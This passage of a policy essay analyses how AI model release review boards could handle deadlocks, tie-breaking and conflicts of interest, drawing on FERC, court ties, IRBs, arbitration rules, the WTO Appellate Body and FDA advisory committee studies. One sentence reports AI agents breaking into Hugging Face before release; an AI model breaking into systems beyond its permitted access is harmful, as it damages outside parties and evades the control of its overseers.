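The Third Circuit upheld the change in December 2023, in the first case under the 2018 amendment. Two associations of power producers had argued that a deadlocked commission has no reasons of its own, so any order it makes by deadlock must be arbitrary. The judges answered that this reasoning would let any opponent cancel a change simply by going to court. They reviewed the result as they would a majority decision, treating the supporters' statement as the commission's rationale and also considering the opponents' statements. They noted that two commissioners would have been a majority if only three had attended. But they did not decide whether the Constitution allows a change to take effect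 when the commission lacks a quorum and perhaps only one commissioner supports it.

FERC's default follows from the view that utilities have the initial right to propose their own rates, which leaves the regulator a largely reactive role under section 205. Someone who thinks a developer should be free to release a model unless a board finds a reason not to will probably favour the same default for AI. But mistakes are easier to correct in rate-setting. The Third Circuit explained that striking down PJM's new rule would have restored the old one, although this could have been disruptive. A court cannot undo the release of a model whose weights are already public.

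### When an earlier decision stands

An appeals court can also default to the lower court's decision. If the US Supreme Court divides equally, the lower court's judgment stands, but the tie sets no precedent.

The U.S. Supreme Court split four to four in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025), a dispute over whether Oklahoma could fund what would have been the country's first religious charter school. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no part in the case and gave no reason. The tie left in place a ruling against the school by Oklahoma's highest court. The Supreme Court issued a one-sentence opinion, and the constitutional question remained open for a later case.

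Recusals can also leave the Supreme Court without a quorum, which is six of its nine justices. In *Baker v. Coates* (2025), a copyright case against the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, five justices took no part. They did not explain why, but several had book deals with Coates's publisher, Penguin Random House. The remaining four could not hear the case. Federal law required them to affirm the lower court's judgment, with the same effect as a tie, if they thought the Court could not hear the case in the next term either.

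A release review board could borrow this approach by letting management's decision stand. This would in effect make release the default, since management normally brings a model to the board because it wants to release it. The Supreme Court's rule that a tied decision sets no precedent is easier to adopt. If a model is released because the board deadlocked, the developer should not be able to call it approved or cite the result in favour of its successor.

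The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, has no earlier judgment to leave in place when it deadlocks. It has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Federal law requires four votes for its most important actions, including opening an investigation. A three–three split therefore blocks an investigation, which favours the person accused.

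Vacancies strengthen this default because the required number of votes stays the same. When only four commissioners are in office, any one of them can block an investigation. After a commissioner left at the end of April 2025, the three who remained could not open an investigation even if they all agreed.

Complainants can ask a court to review the commission's failure to act. To make that review meaningful, courts look at the reasons given by the commissioners who voted to dismiss the complaint. The Third Circuit relied on this practice when it decided how to review FERC's deadlock.

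Any three members of a six-member release review board could ensure a model's release if the board needed four votes to block it, or prevent its release if the board needed four votes to approve it.

### Research ethics boards: a tie means no approval

American institutional review boards, which check the ethics of research on human subjects, hold a study by default if they cannot decide. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule require each board to have at least five members. When the full board reviews a study, more than half of its members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of the members present must approve the study. If eight attend and four vote in favour, the study cannot go ahead, even if the other four abstain.

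The institution's managers cannot override this result. University officials may reject research that the board has approved, but they may not let research go ahead without its approval. If an AI company had the same rule, its chief executive could hold back a model but could not release one without the board's approval.

The regulations also bar members with a conflicting interest from taking part in the review, except to provide information the board requests. Under guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, a board that loses its quorum when a member leaves the meeting cannot vote until it has a quorum again. If the default is to hold a study until the board approves it, recusals can delay the study but cannot let it through without a review.

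For some studies that pose minimal risk, the rules let the chair or an experienced member give approval alone, which makes delay less likely. Only the full board can reject such a study. A release review board could use the same procedure for minor updates to a model.

### When a hold is worth its cost

The argument for holding a release by default is that wrongly releasing a dangerous model would usually be much worse than wrongly delaying a safe one. To express this as a formula, let *p* be the probability that a release would cause serious harm, *C* the loss from wrongly holding a safe model, and *H* the loss from wrongly releasing a harmful one.

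A hold is a mistake if the model is safe, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − *p*)*C*. The expected cost of releasing is *pH*. Holding is the cheaper choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding it are equally bad, the board should hold the model only when the probability of serious harm is above 50%. If a wrongful release is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the board should hold a model even if it thinks there is a 98% chance that the release would be harmless.

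A tied vote means that half the voters put the probability of harm above their threshold, not that the probability is 50%. Suppose everyone accepts a threshold of 1%, two members estimate the risk at 0.5%, and two estimate it at 3%. The average is 1.75%, which favours holding the release. If the estimates were 0.2% and 1.2%, the vote would still be tied two–two, but the average would be 0.7%, which favours release.

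The people writing the charter have to choose a default without knowing the board members' risk estimates. A low risk threshold is a reason to make the default a hold. If the threshold is 1%, a supporter's estimate can be at most one percentage point below it, while an opponent's could be far above it, so the average after a tie will often exceed 1%. This argument is weaker if the threshold is 30%, and it does not apply when the board lacks a quorum, because the relevant probability is then the risk from a model the board has not judged.

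Some public statements imply a risk threshold of zero. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Taken literally, this would prevent a board from ever approving a frontier model, since nobody can show that the probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. A board needs a positive threshold, even if it is far below 1%.

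The board also needs to decide whose losses to include in *C*. OpenAI's committee is allowed to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, so it should leave out shareholders' lost profits. It could still include the benefits users would lose.

### Delay, obstruction and internal use

Those benefits may be large, and the people who would have received them may never know what they lost because of a delay. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that letting AI work more autonomously in areas such as driving and drug discovery could save time and potentially lives, as Business Standard reported. He was not discussing release reviews, but if a board holds back a model that would have helped researchers find a drug sooner, some patients may die because of the delay.

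This objection raises *C* and therefore the threshold. A longer hold also raises the threshold. If each week of delay is a loss of one unit and a harmful release is a loss of 99, the threshold is 1% for a one-week hold and 10% for an eleven-week hold. The board should also use the time to run further tests or fill an empty seat. Otherwise it will face the same decision after the delay, with no new information.

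A hold default also gives opponents of a release a reason to obstruct the board. Suppose only three members of the five-person board are available and the quorum is three. If two support the release, the third can prevent it by staying away. But a release default gives supporters the same tactic, and it gives the developer a reason to provide information late and let the deadline pass.

The default outcome of a deadlock determines who benefits from obstruction. If a wrongful release would do far more harm than a wrongful delay, obstruction by opponents of the release is less dangerous than obstruction by its supporters, but the board can still discourage it. It could require members to explain their positions in writing, as FERC does, and extend the requirement to members who miss the vote.

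A harder objection for a release review board is that the company may still use a held model internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

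In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that a model can cause damage outside the company developing it before its release. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

If internal use would cause a share *s* of the harm anyway, a hold prevents only the rest, and the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + (1 − *s*)*H*). With *H* = 99*C*, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2% if *s* is one half, and to about 9% if *s* is nine tenths.

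Internal use therefore weakens the case for a hold that covers only outside customers. Extending the hold to the company's own staff would prevent more harm, but researchers may need the model to find out what is wrong with it. A board could allow safety testing under strict controls while stopping other internal use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a form of hold default for an even earlier stage. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and should stop by default if that documentation is missing. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence, although OpenAI describes that standard as aspirational. The proposal does not explain what should happen if reviewers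 disagree about whether the documentation is good enough.

### Time limits and partial release

A time limit can keep a hold from delaying a release indefinitely, but a vague limit may achieve little. US administrative law has long required agencies to conclude matters with "reasonable dispatch" and allowed courts to act against unreasonable delay. *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (Tomlinson 1978) found that these provisions had done little to reduce delay. A release review board would do better with a fixed number of days, counted from when it has received the evidence it needs, so that the developer gains nothing by supplying that evidence slowly.

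A rule can set a deadline and still block the release if the deadline passes without a decision. The U.S. Code's *Congressional review* section on Alaskan natural gas has a 60-day limit, like FERC's, but the opposite default. A presidential decision on how to transport the gas takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress becomes law within that time. If none does, the president has another 30 days to propose a new decision.

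A release review board could treat a deadlock in the same way. The model would stay unreleased, but the developer could return with better safeguards or a narrower release plan and start a new review period. If the board was likely to deadlock again, the charter could provide for a tie-breaking procedure instead.

The narrower plan might be a partial release. *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) concerned a permit to build a nuclear reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The permit did not allow the company to operate the reactor without a further safety review, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this two-stage process. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once the company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. An AI developer could gain a similar advantage from limited access if its customers came to depend on the model.

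OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing limited access in November 2026. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one approach was to offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full capabilities to the public. A developer can also attach conditions to a wider release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and calls for stronger safeguards because of that ability.

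A board can use the formula to judge when a partial release makes sense. Suppose limited access would provide 40% of the benefits of a public release but 5% of the potential harm. With *H* = 99*C*, limited access is better than no access if the probability of serious harm from a public release is below about 7.5%. At 3%, the board should refuse public access but allow limited access. These percentages are illustrative, and a real board would have to estimate them from tests and from who would receive the model.

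Voting in stages could also limit the effect of a deadlock. Suppose two of four members favour public access, one favours limited access and one wants no release. A single vote on public access would tie. If the board first voted on whether to allow at least limited access, three members would say yes. The second vote, on public access, would still tie, but the charter could keep the model at the last level the board approved. The votes should begin with access that the developer can withdraw and end with open weights.

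## Breaking a tie: what arbitration and appeal bodies do

A tie-breaking rule, unlike a default outcome, produces a decision, usually by giving one person more power than the others. Arbitration has well-developed rules of this kind. The parties hire private judges to settle their dispute, and often each side picks one, so drafters have to plan for an even split.

A release review board could have the same problem. Suppose it has four members, two chosen by the developer and two by outsiders, such as a group of universities. If each pair votes together, every contested release ends in a tie.

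### An odd number of seats

The simplest remedy for a tie is a fifth seat. Under section 15 of England's *Arbitration Act 1996*, parties who agree on an even number of arbitrators get an additional one as chair unless they agree otherwise. The *2026 Arbitration Rules* of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a major provider of commercial arbitration, allow only one arbitrator or three. At the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body for disputes between foreign investors and states, parties can choose any odd number, according to the notes in Ongur Partners' *Icsid Rules Of Procedure For Arbitration Proceedings*.

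Whoever chooses the extra member gains power. Under the English default rules, each party appoints one arbitrator and those two appoint the chair. At the ICC, an administrative body called the Court appoints the tribunal's president unless the parties have agreed on another method (ICC, 2026).

If a developer chose the fifth member of the four-member board, it would have a three-to-two majority. If the four members had to agree on the fifth, each side could veto the other's candidates. They would probably choose someone whose votes neither side could predict, but they might fail to choose anyone.

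A fifth member also changes the discussion before the vote, because each pair needs only one more vote and so has a reason to argue its case to the fifth member instead of to the other pair. A five-member board can still tie if one member abstains or steps aside. It can also deadlock when there are more than two options, and Trans-Lex's *Decision making by panel of arbitrators*, a commentary on transnational commercial law, warns that even a three-member tribunal can deadlock.

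### A casting vote for the chair

The board could instead keep its four seats and give the chair a casting vote. If the chair is one of the two members the developer chose, those two can approve a release on their own, but the outsiders need a third vote to refuse one. The developer's side then has little reason to compromise, as long as its two members vote together.

Rotating the chair between the two sides would look fairer, but a developer that controls its launch dates could submit difficult models when a member it chose was in the chair. The board could prevent this by drawing lots for the chair after each submission. That would be fair over many cases, but the outcome of each contested release would depend on the draw.

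A casting vote is less one-sided if it belongs to a fifth person who votes only on ties. When all four members vote on a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as an ordinary fifth vote, because one more vote can't overturn a three–one majority. The results can differ when a member is absent. An ordinary fifth vote could turn two–one into two–two, but a fifth person who votes only on ties would have to let the majority decision stand.

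### A chair who can decide alone

Some arbitration rules give the chair more than a casting vote. If an ICC tribunal has no majority, its president makes the award alone (Article 35 of the rules in force since June 2026, previously Article 32 of the 2021 rules). Similarly, under section 20 of the English Act, the chair's view prevails by default when there is neither unanimity nor a majority, so the chair can impose a result that no other arbitrator supports. This power is broader than the casting vote that the legal publisher i-law describes.

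Other rules require the chair to have the support of at least one other member. The arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) require a majority for any award. The ICSID Convention, which Britain reproduces in the *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966*, requires a majority of all the tribunal's members.

| Rules | Needed for an award | If there is no majority |
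|---|---|---|
| ICC, Article 35 (formerly 32) | Majority | The president decides alone |
| *Arbitration Act 1996*, section 20 | Majority | The chair's view prevails, unless the parties agreed otherwise |
| UNCITRAL, Article 33 | Majority | No award, but the presiding arbitrator may decide procedural questions |
| ICSID Convention, Article 48 | Majority of all members | The article has no fallback |

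When an award requires a majority, the chair may have to side with one party's nominee. Suppose a three-member tribunal is deciding how much one company owes another. The chair thinks $50 million is right, but the claimant's nominee will not go below $80 million and the respondent's nominee will not go above $30 million. If the chair wants an award as close as possible to $50 million, she will join the respondent's nominee, because $30 million is $20 million below her figure and $80 million is $30 million above it.

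If the respondent's nominee realises this, he can demand an even lower figure, because anything above $20 million is still closer to the chair's view than $80 million is. The award could therefore end up between $20 million and $30 million, even though the chair thought $50 million was right.

Under the ICC rule, the chair can award $50 million by herself. The nominees no longer gain anything by holding out, and they can influence the result only by changing her mind. This is an argument about incentives, and a conscientious chair might refuse to bargain under either rule. The disadvantage of the ICC rule is that the chair doesn't have to convince anyone else, so one person's mistake can decide the case.

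The same difference would affect a release. Suppose the developer's two members want public access, the outsiders' two want no release, and the fifth member, the chair, wants limited access. No option has three votes. Under a majority rule, the chair has to either persuade two other members to accept limited access or join one of the pairs. If the chair can decide alone, limited access wins with one vote out of five.

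If the board voted in stages, from the narrowest access to the widest, it would reach the same result without giving the chair any special power, because three members would support at least limited access but only two would support public access. The board might still need the chair to decide questions whose options have no such order, such as which of several safeguards to require.

### An umpire

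An umpire in arbitration takes over only if the arbitrators disagree. Under section 21 of the English Act, the umpire attends the proceedings and receives the same documents as the arbitrators, but the arbitrators decide the case as long as they can agree. If they cannot agree on a matter, they must notify the parties, and the umpire replaces them and has the powers of a sole arbitrator. If they fail to give notice, a party can ask a court to order the replacement.

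On the four-member board, a two–two split would therefore give the whole decision to the umpire. Knowing this in advance, the members might be more willing to compromise if neither side could predict the umpire's decision.

For example, suppose each side thinks limited access is 60% as good as getting its own way. If the board cannot agree, the umpire will choose either public access or no release. The developer's members prefer limited access if they think the umpire has less than a 60% chance of choosing public access. The outsiders' members prefer it if they think that chance is above 40%. If both sides put the chance at 50%, they have a reason to compromise. If both put it at 80%, the developer's members would do better to disagree and let the umpire decide.

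Under the English rule, a disagreement between arbitrators on any matter relating to the arbitration can bring in the umpire, who then replaces them for the whole case. Copying that wording would be risky for a release review board, because members who expected the umpire to side with them could start a dispute over a meeting date to get the whole case moved to the umpire. The charter could limit the umpire to deciding the question that caused the tie.

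The Act moved away from an older presumption in favour of umpires. i-law attributes this change to how common three-member tribunals are in commercial contracts. Umpires may still suit a release review board that normally reaches agreement, because the board would have a prepared tie-breaker without giving that person a vote in every case. But it would have to pay the umpire to follow every review, even when there was nothing for the umpire to decide.

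### Referral to a larger panel

Committees of three do much of the ICC Court's administrative work, which includes checking draft awards and deciding whether to replace arbitrators. These committees must be unanimous. If a committee cannot agree or prefers not to decide, it refers the matter to a special committee of at least seven, which decides by majority. The president or vice-president in the chair breaks any tie.

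Any member of the smaller committee can force a referral to the larger one, but the person who selects the larger committee's members may gain more from the referral. At the ICC, the Court's president normally selects the members of both committees.

Doubling the four-member release review board would do little to break a tie if the developer and the outsiders each chose two more people, because the larger panel could split four to four. Someone else would have to choose the extra members, or the panel would need an odd number of members or a casting vote.

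Referral also takes time. Under a hold default, members who oppose a release could vote against it in the first round just to delay it, and the other members might accept more safeguards to avoid the delay. Members might also refer an unpopular decision to avoid putting their names to it. These problems matter less if the smaller panel handles only minor model updates.

### An outside authority

An outside authority can either fill a seat or make the disputed decision itself. English courts can appoint arbitrators when the agreed procedure fails, and the ICC Court appoints one for a party that does not nominate its own. ICSID's *Administrative Council* describes an example of the second approach, where an outside authority decides whether to disqualify an arbitrator if the other members are equally divided.

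Filling a seat on the release review board requires less of an authority than deciding on a release. A court or a university association could choose a fifth member without seeing any confidential test results, and that member could then hear many cases. To decide on a release, the authority would need access to the evidence and staff who understood it. A government agency might have both, but the developer and the outsiders would then have to consider the agency's politics as well as the model's safety.

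Like an umpire, an outside authority can encourage or discourage compromise, depending on how members expect it to decide. If the developer's members expect it to choose a candidate they like, they have no reason to agree on anyone else.

### The WTO Appellate Body

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how a government can cause a deadlock by refusing to fill seats. It was created to hear appeals against the rulings of panels, which are the first to decide trade disputes between governments. It is supposed to have seven members, and the WTO's working procedures for appeals assign three of them to each case so that votes cannot split evenly.

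The weak point was the appointment process. Appellate Body members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. WTO member governments appoint them by consensus through the Dispute Settlement Body, so one government can block an appointment by formally objecting.

In May 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO’s Appellate Body Loses Its Quorum*, the United States complained of "abstract discussions" in his opinions that went beyond the body's mandate. WTO governments filled his seat while Barack Obama was still president. The Trump administration then blocked further reappointments as members' terms expired.

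In August 2018, the United States refused a second term for Appellate Body member Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing. Raja (2018) reported in *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment* that US refusals would leave the body with only three members once his term ended. From October, one more departure would prevent it from hearing new appeals.

The United States also rejected more than a dozen proposals to start selecting new Appellate Body members. According to *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019), its main stated reason was that members kept working on appeals after their terms expired. That practice helps protect the Appellate Body against deadlock by preventing an expired term from interrupting a case.

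The terms of two of the last three members of the WTO's appeals body ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one member. A week earlier, governments were still arguing over whether the members could finish a handful of pending cases, according to Reuters' *WTO tussles over hard stop or phase-out of appeals system* (2019).

Panels continued to hear disputes, as Van Luchene (2022) explained in *The MPIA*, but a government that lost could prevent the ruling from becoming binding just by appealing. A notice of appeal stops the WTO from adopting a panel's report, and nobody was left to hear the appeal, so the dispute stayed unsettled, as de Andrade (2020) pointed out in *Procedural innovations in the MPIA*. By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings "into the void", according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, which attributes the count to the WTO.

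In March 2020 the European Union and 15 other WTO members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agreed to send appeals against one another to arbitration, under an existing WTO provision. It does not depend on American approval of appointments, but it covers only governments that have joined. In other disputes, the loser can still appeal to a body that lacks the quorum to hear the case.

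#### Keeping the seats filled

If the developer and the outsiders both had to approve every new chair, either side could disable a release review board by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. As with other kinds of obstruction, the side that preferred the default outcome would have a reason to do this.

Arbitration rules make this tactic harder. If one party to an English arbitration fails to appoint its arbitrator on time, the other can give seven days' notice and then have its own arbitrator decide the case alone, though a court can set that appointment aside. The threat is effective, but it would be dangerous on a release review board. A loose group of universities is more likely to miss a deadline than a developer with a legal department, and if it did, the developer's choices would control the board. The ICC's approach is safer because a neutral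 body fills the seat and the late party loses only its right to choose.

The ICC Court can also let the remaining arbitrators finish a case if one dies or the Court removes one after the last hearing or the final written submissions. A release review board could follow this rule once its members had heard all the evidence, but if only two remained, they could still disagree.

Blocking appointments may be the only way to object to a board that exceeds its powers. The United States argued that the WTO Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and a developer might say the same of a board that began to rule on the developer's prices or choice of customers. A separate procedure for disputes over the board's remit would let the developer object without leaving the board short of members.

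The WTO's substitute would be harder for a release review board to copy. Governments that wanted appeals could agree to be bound in disputes with one another. The board's outside members could set up a new panel, but its decisions would bind the developer only if the developer agreed or the law required it.

### People who are not before the board

Arbitrators settle a dispute between parties who agreed to arbitration and who will bear most of the consequences. The parties can change almost all the English rules described here, which are defaults, because mainly their own money and rights are at stake. A model's release also affects people who are not before the board and did not help choose its members. Outsiders may appoint half the board, but they cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. If the developer and the outsiders agreed to change the tie-breaking rule a week before a launch,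 the public could bear the consequences without having agreed to the change.

Compromise also works differently. An award of $50 million is halfway between zero and $100 million, but limited access may remove most of a release's danger or hardly any of it, depending on who gets the model and what it can do. A chair who chooses limited access because it lies between the two sides' positions has not shown that it is safe.

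An arbitral tribunal also needs to reach a result, because the parties came to it to end their dispute. A release review board can hold a model back and review it again when there is more evidence. If a wrongful release would be much worse than a wrongful delay, holding the model by default may be a better response to a tie than a casting vote, which would let one person release a model that half the board opposed.

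UNCITRAL's division of powers would suit a release review board well. Under Article 33, the presiding arbitrator can decide procedural questions alone if there is no majority, and the tribunal can revise those decisions. The board's chair could likewise keep work going after a tie by ordering another test or setting the date of the next vote, but releasing the model would still take a majority.

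## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how much it changes votes

On the five-member board described earlier, a tie becomes possible once the member who owns shares in the developer steps aside. Whether she must depends on what the board counts as a conflict of interest. A broad definition excludes more members and makes deadlock more common, while a narrow one lets members vote on releases from which they stand to gain. The best evidence on how much conflicts change votes comes from US committees that advise on new drugs. Most financial ties on those committees seem to be associated with small differences in voting, but a seat on the drug company's own advisory board is associated with a large one.

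### The ties that matter for a release

A member who owns shares in the developer or is paid by it has a direct reason to want a release approved. Research funding and computing credits create a less direct incentive. A scientist whose laboratory uses a developer's models for free may fear losing access if she votes against a release, even if the company has never paid her. The hope of a job with the developer is the hardest tie to detect, because it leaves no record until the member and the company start talking.

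Members can also have ties to someone other than the developer. A shareholder in a rival company could gain from a delay. An official may want a model released because her agency plans to use it, or held back because of a policy dispute with the company. Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has a government role. A member who has publicly called a model too dangerous may also find it awkward to vote to release it later.

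The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates actual conflicts from apparent ones when it reviews the outside experts on its advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or child. An "appearance issue" arises when a member's interests or relationships, such as a close relationship with one of the parties, could make people doubt her impartiality.

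A conflict of interest is "actual" here if the member stands to gain or lose from the decision, whether or not this biases her judgment.

An opinion is different from an interest. A member who thinks current safety tests are unreliable may vote against most releases, but she gains nothing by doing so, and better tests could change her mind. Boards choose experts partly for their considered views, so a rule that excluded everyone with an opinion would leave only people who had never thought about the subject. The two can overlap if, for example, a campaign group pays a member's salary because of her opinions, since she could lose income by changing them.

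Written conflict-of-interest rules do not show how a board applies them. Between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent members 496 invitations to meetings of its opioid committees. Fifteen ended in recusal, and in eight other cases the agency let a member take part despite a conflict or the appearance of one. GAO found that the public could not tell how the FDA decided which financial interests were disqualifying. The agency had withdrawn its published ten-step method in 2019 and had not replaced it.

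### The red, orange and green lists

International arbitration has the most detailed public classification of conflicts of interest, the International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024). Arbitrators and many courts use the guidelines, although they are not law. The guidelines contain one test for disqualification and another, which is easier to meet, for disclosure.

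An arbitrator must decline or give up a case if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts about her impartiality or independence. Doubts are justifiable if that person would think something other than the merits of the case was likely to influence her. She must also disclose anything that might make the parties doubt her impartiality or independence, even if a reasonable outsider would not. If she is unsure whether to disclose something, she should.

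A board member who discloses an interest is not admitting that she has a conflict. This distinction matters because members would disclose much less if they lost their seat every time they did so.

The lists then apply these tests to common situations. Red-list situations are conflicts. The parties cannot waive the most serious ones and can waive the others only by express consent. An arbitrator must disclose an orange-list situation but can serve if nobody objects in time. If someone objects, the authority that hears the challenge applies the reasonable-person test. Green-list situations need no disclosure.

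Shares appear on all of the lists, depending on the size of the holding and the kind of company.

| The arbitrator's holding | List | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A significant financial interest in a party | Red, non-waivable | She cannot serve |
| Shares in a privately held party | Red, waivable | She can serve only if the parties expressly agree |
| A material holding in a publicly listed party | Orange | She must disclose it |
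| An insignificant holding in a publicly listed party | Green | She need not disclose it |

Oddly, this would put a few shares in Anthropic, which is now publicly listed, on the green list, but the same value of shares in OpenAI, which is not listed, on the red list. One possible justification is that owners of private shares often cannot sell them when a conflict appears. A release review board might prefer a limit based on what the shares are worth to the member. In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded committee members who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company.

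The lists also separate opinions about a subject from opinions about a case. A law review article on an issue that also arises in the arbitration is on the green list. Publicly advocating a position on the case itself, including on social media, is on the orange list. The orange list also includes past employment by a party and two or more appointments by the same party within three years. Hoped-for employment is on neither the red nor the orange list, so it would fall under the general tests.

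A release review board could copy most of this, but consent works differently. In an arbitration, each party has a reason to refuse an arbitrator with ties to the other. In a release review, the developer is often the only party. It would accept a member who owned its shares, and the people the release might harm are not there to object.

### California's rules for AI auditors

A California law enacted on 9 September 2026 sets independence rules for AI auditors, though not for people who vote on releases. It creates a public registry of auditors, and from 2029 only those registered may carry out the audits it covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. This resembles the arbitrators'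 reasonable-person test.

The law also bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts would also have barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version mentions neither period.

Without a waiting period, an auditor who wants a job at the company can finish a friendly audit and apply the next day. The general ban on impaired independence might cover an auditor who had planned this, but someone would have to prove it, whereas a 12-month waiting period requires no proof of intent.

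Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, the same day. It sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a board member used to work for the developer and still owns $3 million in vested shares. If a release would raise their value by 2%, a deciding vote in favour is worth $60,000 to her. That gives her a financial interest, however honest she is. Selling the shares would remove that interest, but her past employment and her friendships at the company would remain. Under the arbitrators' lists, she would have to disclose these ties but could still serve unless a challenge succeeded.

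Recusal is also a poor remedy if the board reviews only one developer. OpenAI's committee considers only OpenAI's models, so a member with a disqualifying stake in the company would have to sit out every release. It would be better not to appoint her, or to make her sell the stake first. Recusal suits a board that reviews several developers, because a member with a stake in one could still vote on the others' releases.

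A scientist whose research depends on a competitor's money also has a conflict, but it is unclear which way it would push her. A delay might help her funder win customers. But a strict decision might also set a standard that the funder's next model would have to meet, which would give her a reason to vote for release. Either incentive could influence her vote, and neither relates to the model's safety, so the board can treat this as a conflict without knowing which is stronger.

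The third member is a campaigner who wants all releases halted. If she has only argued this in general terms, it is an opinion, and the arbitrators' lists would not require her to disclose it. If she has campaigned against the model now under review, she should disclose that, and someone else should judge whether she can still be fair. If no evidence could persuade her to approve any model, she has already decided every case, as has a member who would approve everything. Deciding in advance like this is not in itself a conflict of interest, and should be dealt with in the appointment process.

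Advocacy groups can depend on money from the industry they are supposed to watch. In medicine, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive donations from drug, device and biotechnology companies, and that 12% get more than half of their money from industry. A board with a seat for the public should ask separately who funds its public member's employer.

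### Votes on new drugs

The FDA's drug committees consist mostly of outside scientists who vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. The agency makes the final decision. Because the votes and many of the members' financial ties are public, researchers can compare the two.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. They worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict. They also took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific drugs and compared the votes of people with and without conflicts at the same meeting.

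People with any financial tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 50 of 100 people without ties voted yes, about 55 of 100 people with ties would. The article describes this as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug, but the figure compares individual votes. Removing everyone with a tie would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

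Surprisingly, members with ties to a rival company were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, while those with ties to its own maker were 0.74 times as likely. The second figure comes from only 11 meetings, and its interval runs from 0.39 to 1.39, so the bias could run in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The FDA might also have screened out more of the people with strong ties to the maker.

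A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a different pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) between two groups.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the maker's favour, compared with no ties | p-value |
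|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To both the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| On advisory boards only for the maker | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If members without ties voted yes half the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that members tied only to the maker did so about 60% of the time. For members on the maker's advisory boards, the figure would be about 83%. The 83% estimate probably rests on few votes, because the summary of the study in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) does not list advisory boards among the most common ties. Members who owned part of the company or gave paid talks for it also tended to vote more favourably, if they had no ties to competitors.

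Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties only to competitors, which makes the odd result in the smaller study look less reliable. Ties to both sides could still have a small effect that the data could not confirm, since her estimate for members with such ties was 1.16, slightly above 1.

Neither study shows that the money caused the votes. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs. The cause matters little when a review board is deciding who should vote, because the member leans towards the company either way. But it does affect the remedy, since returning the money might help if it caused the bias, but a member the company picked for her views will still hold them after she gives up the fee.

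Other research shows a less clear link between members' financial ties and their votes. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

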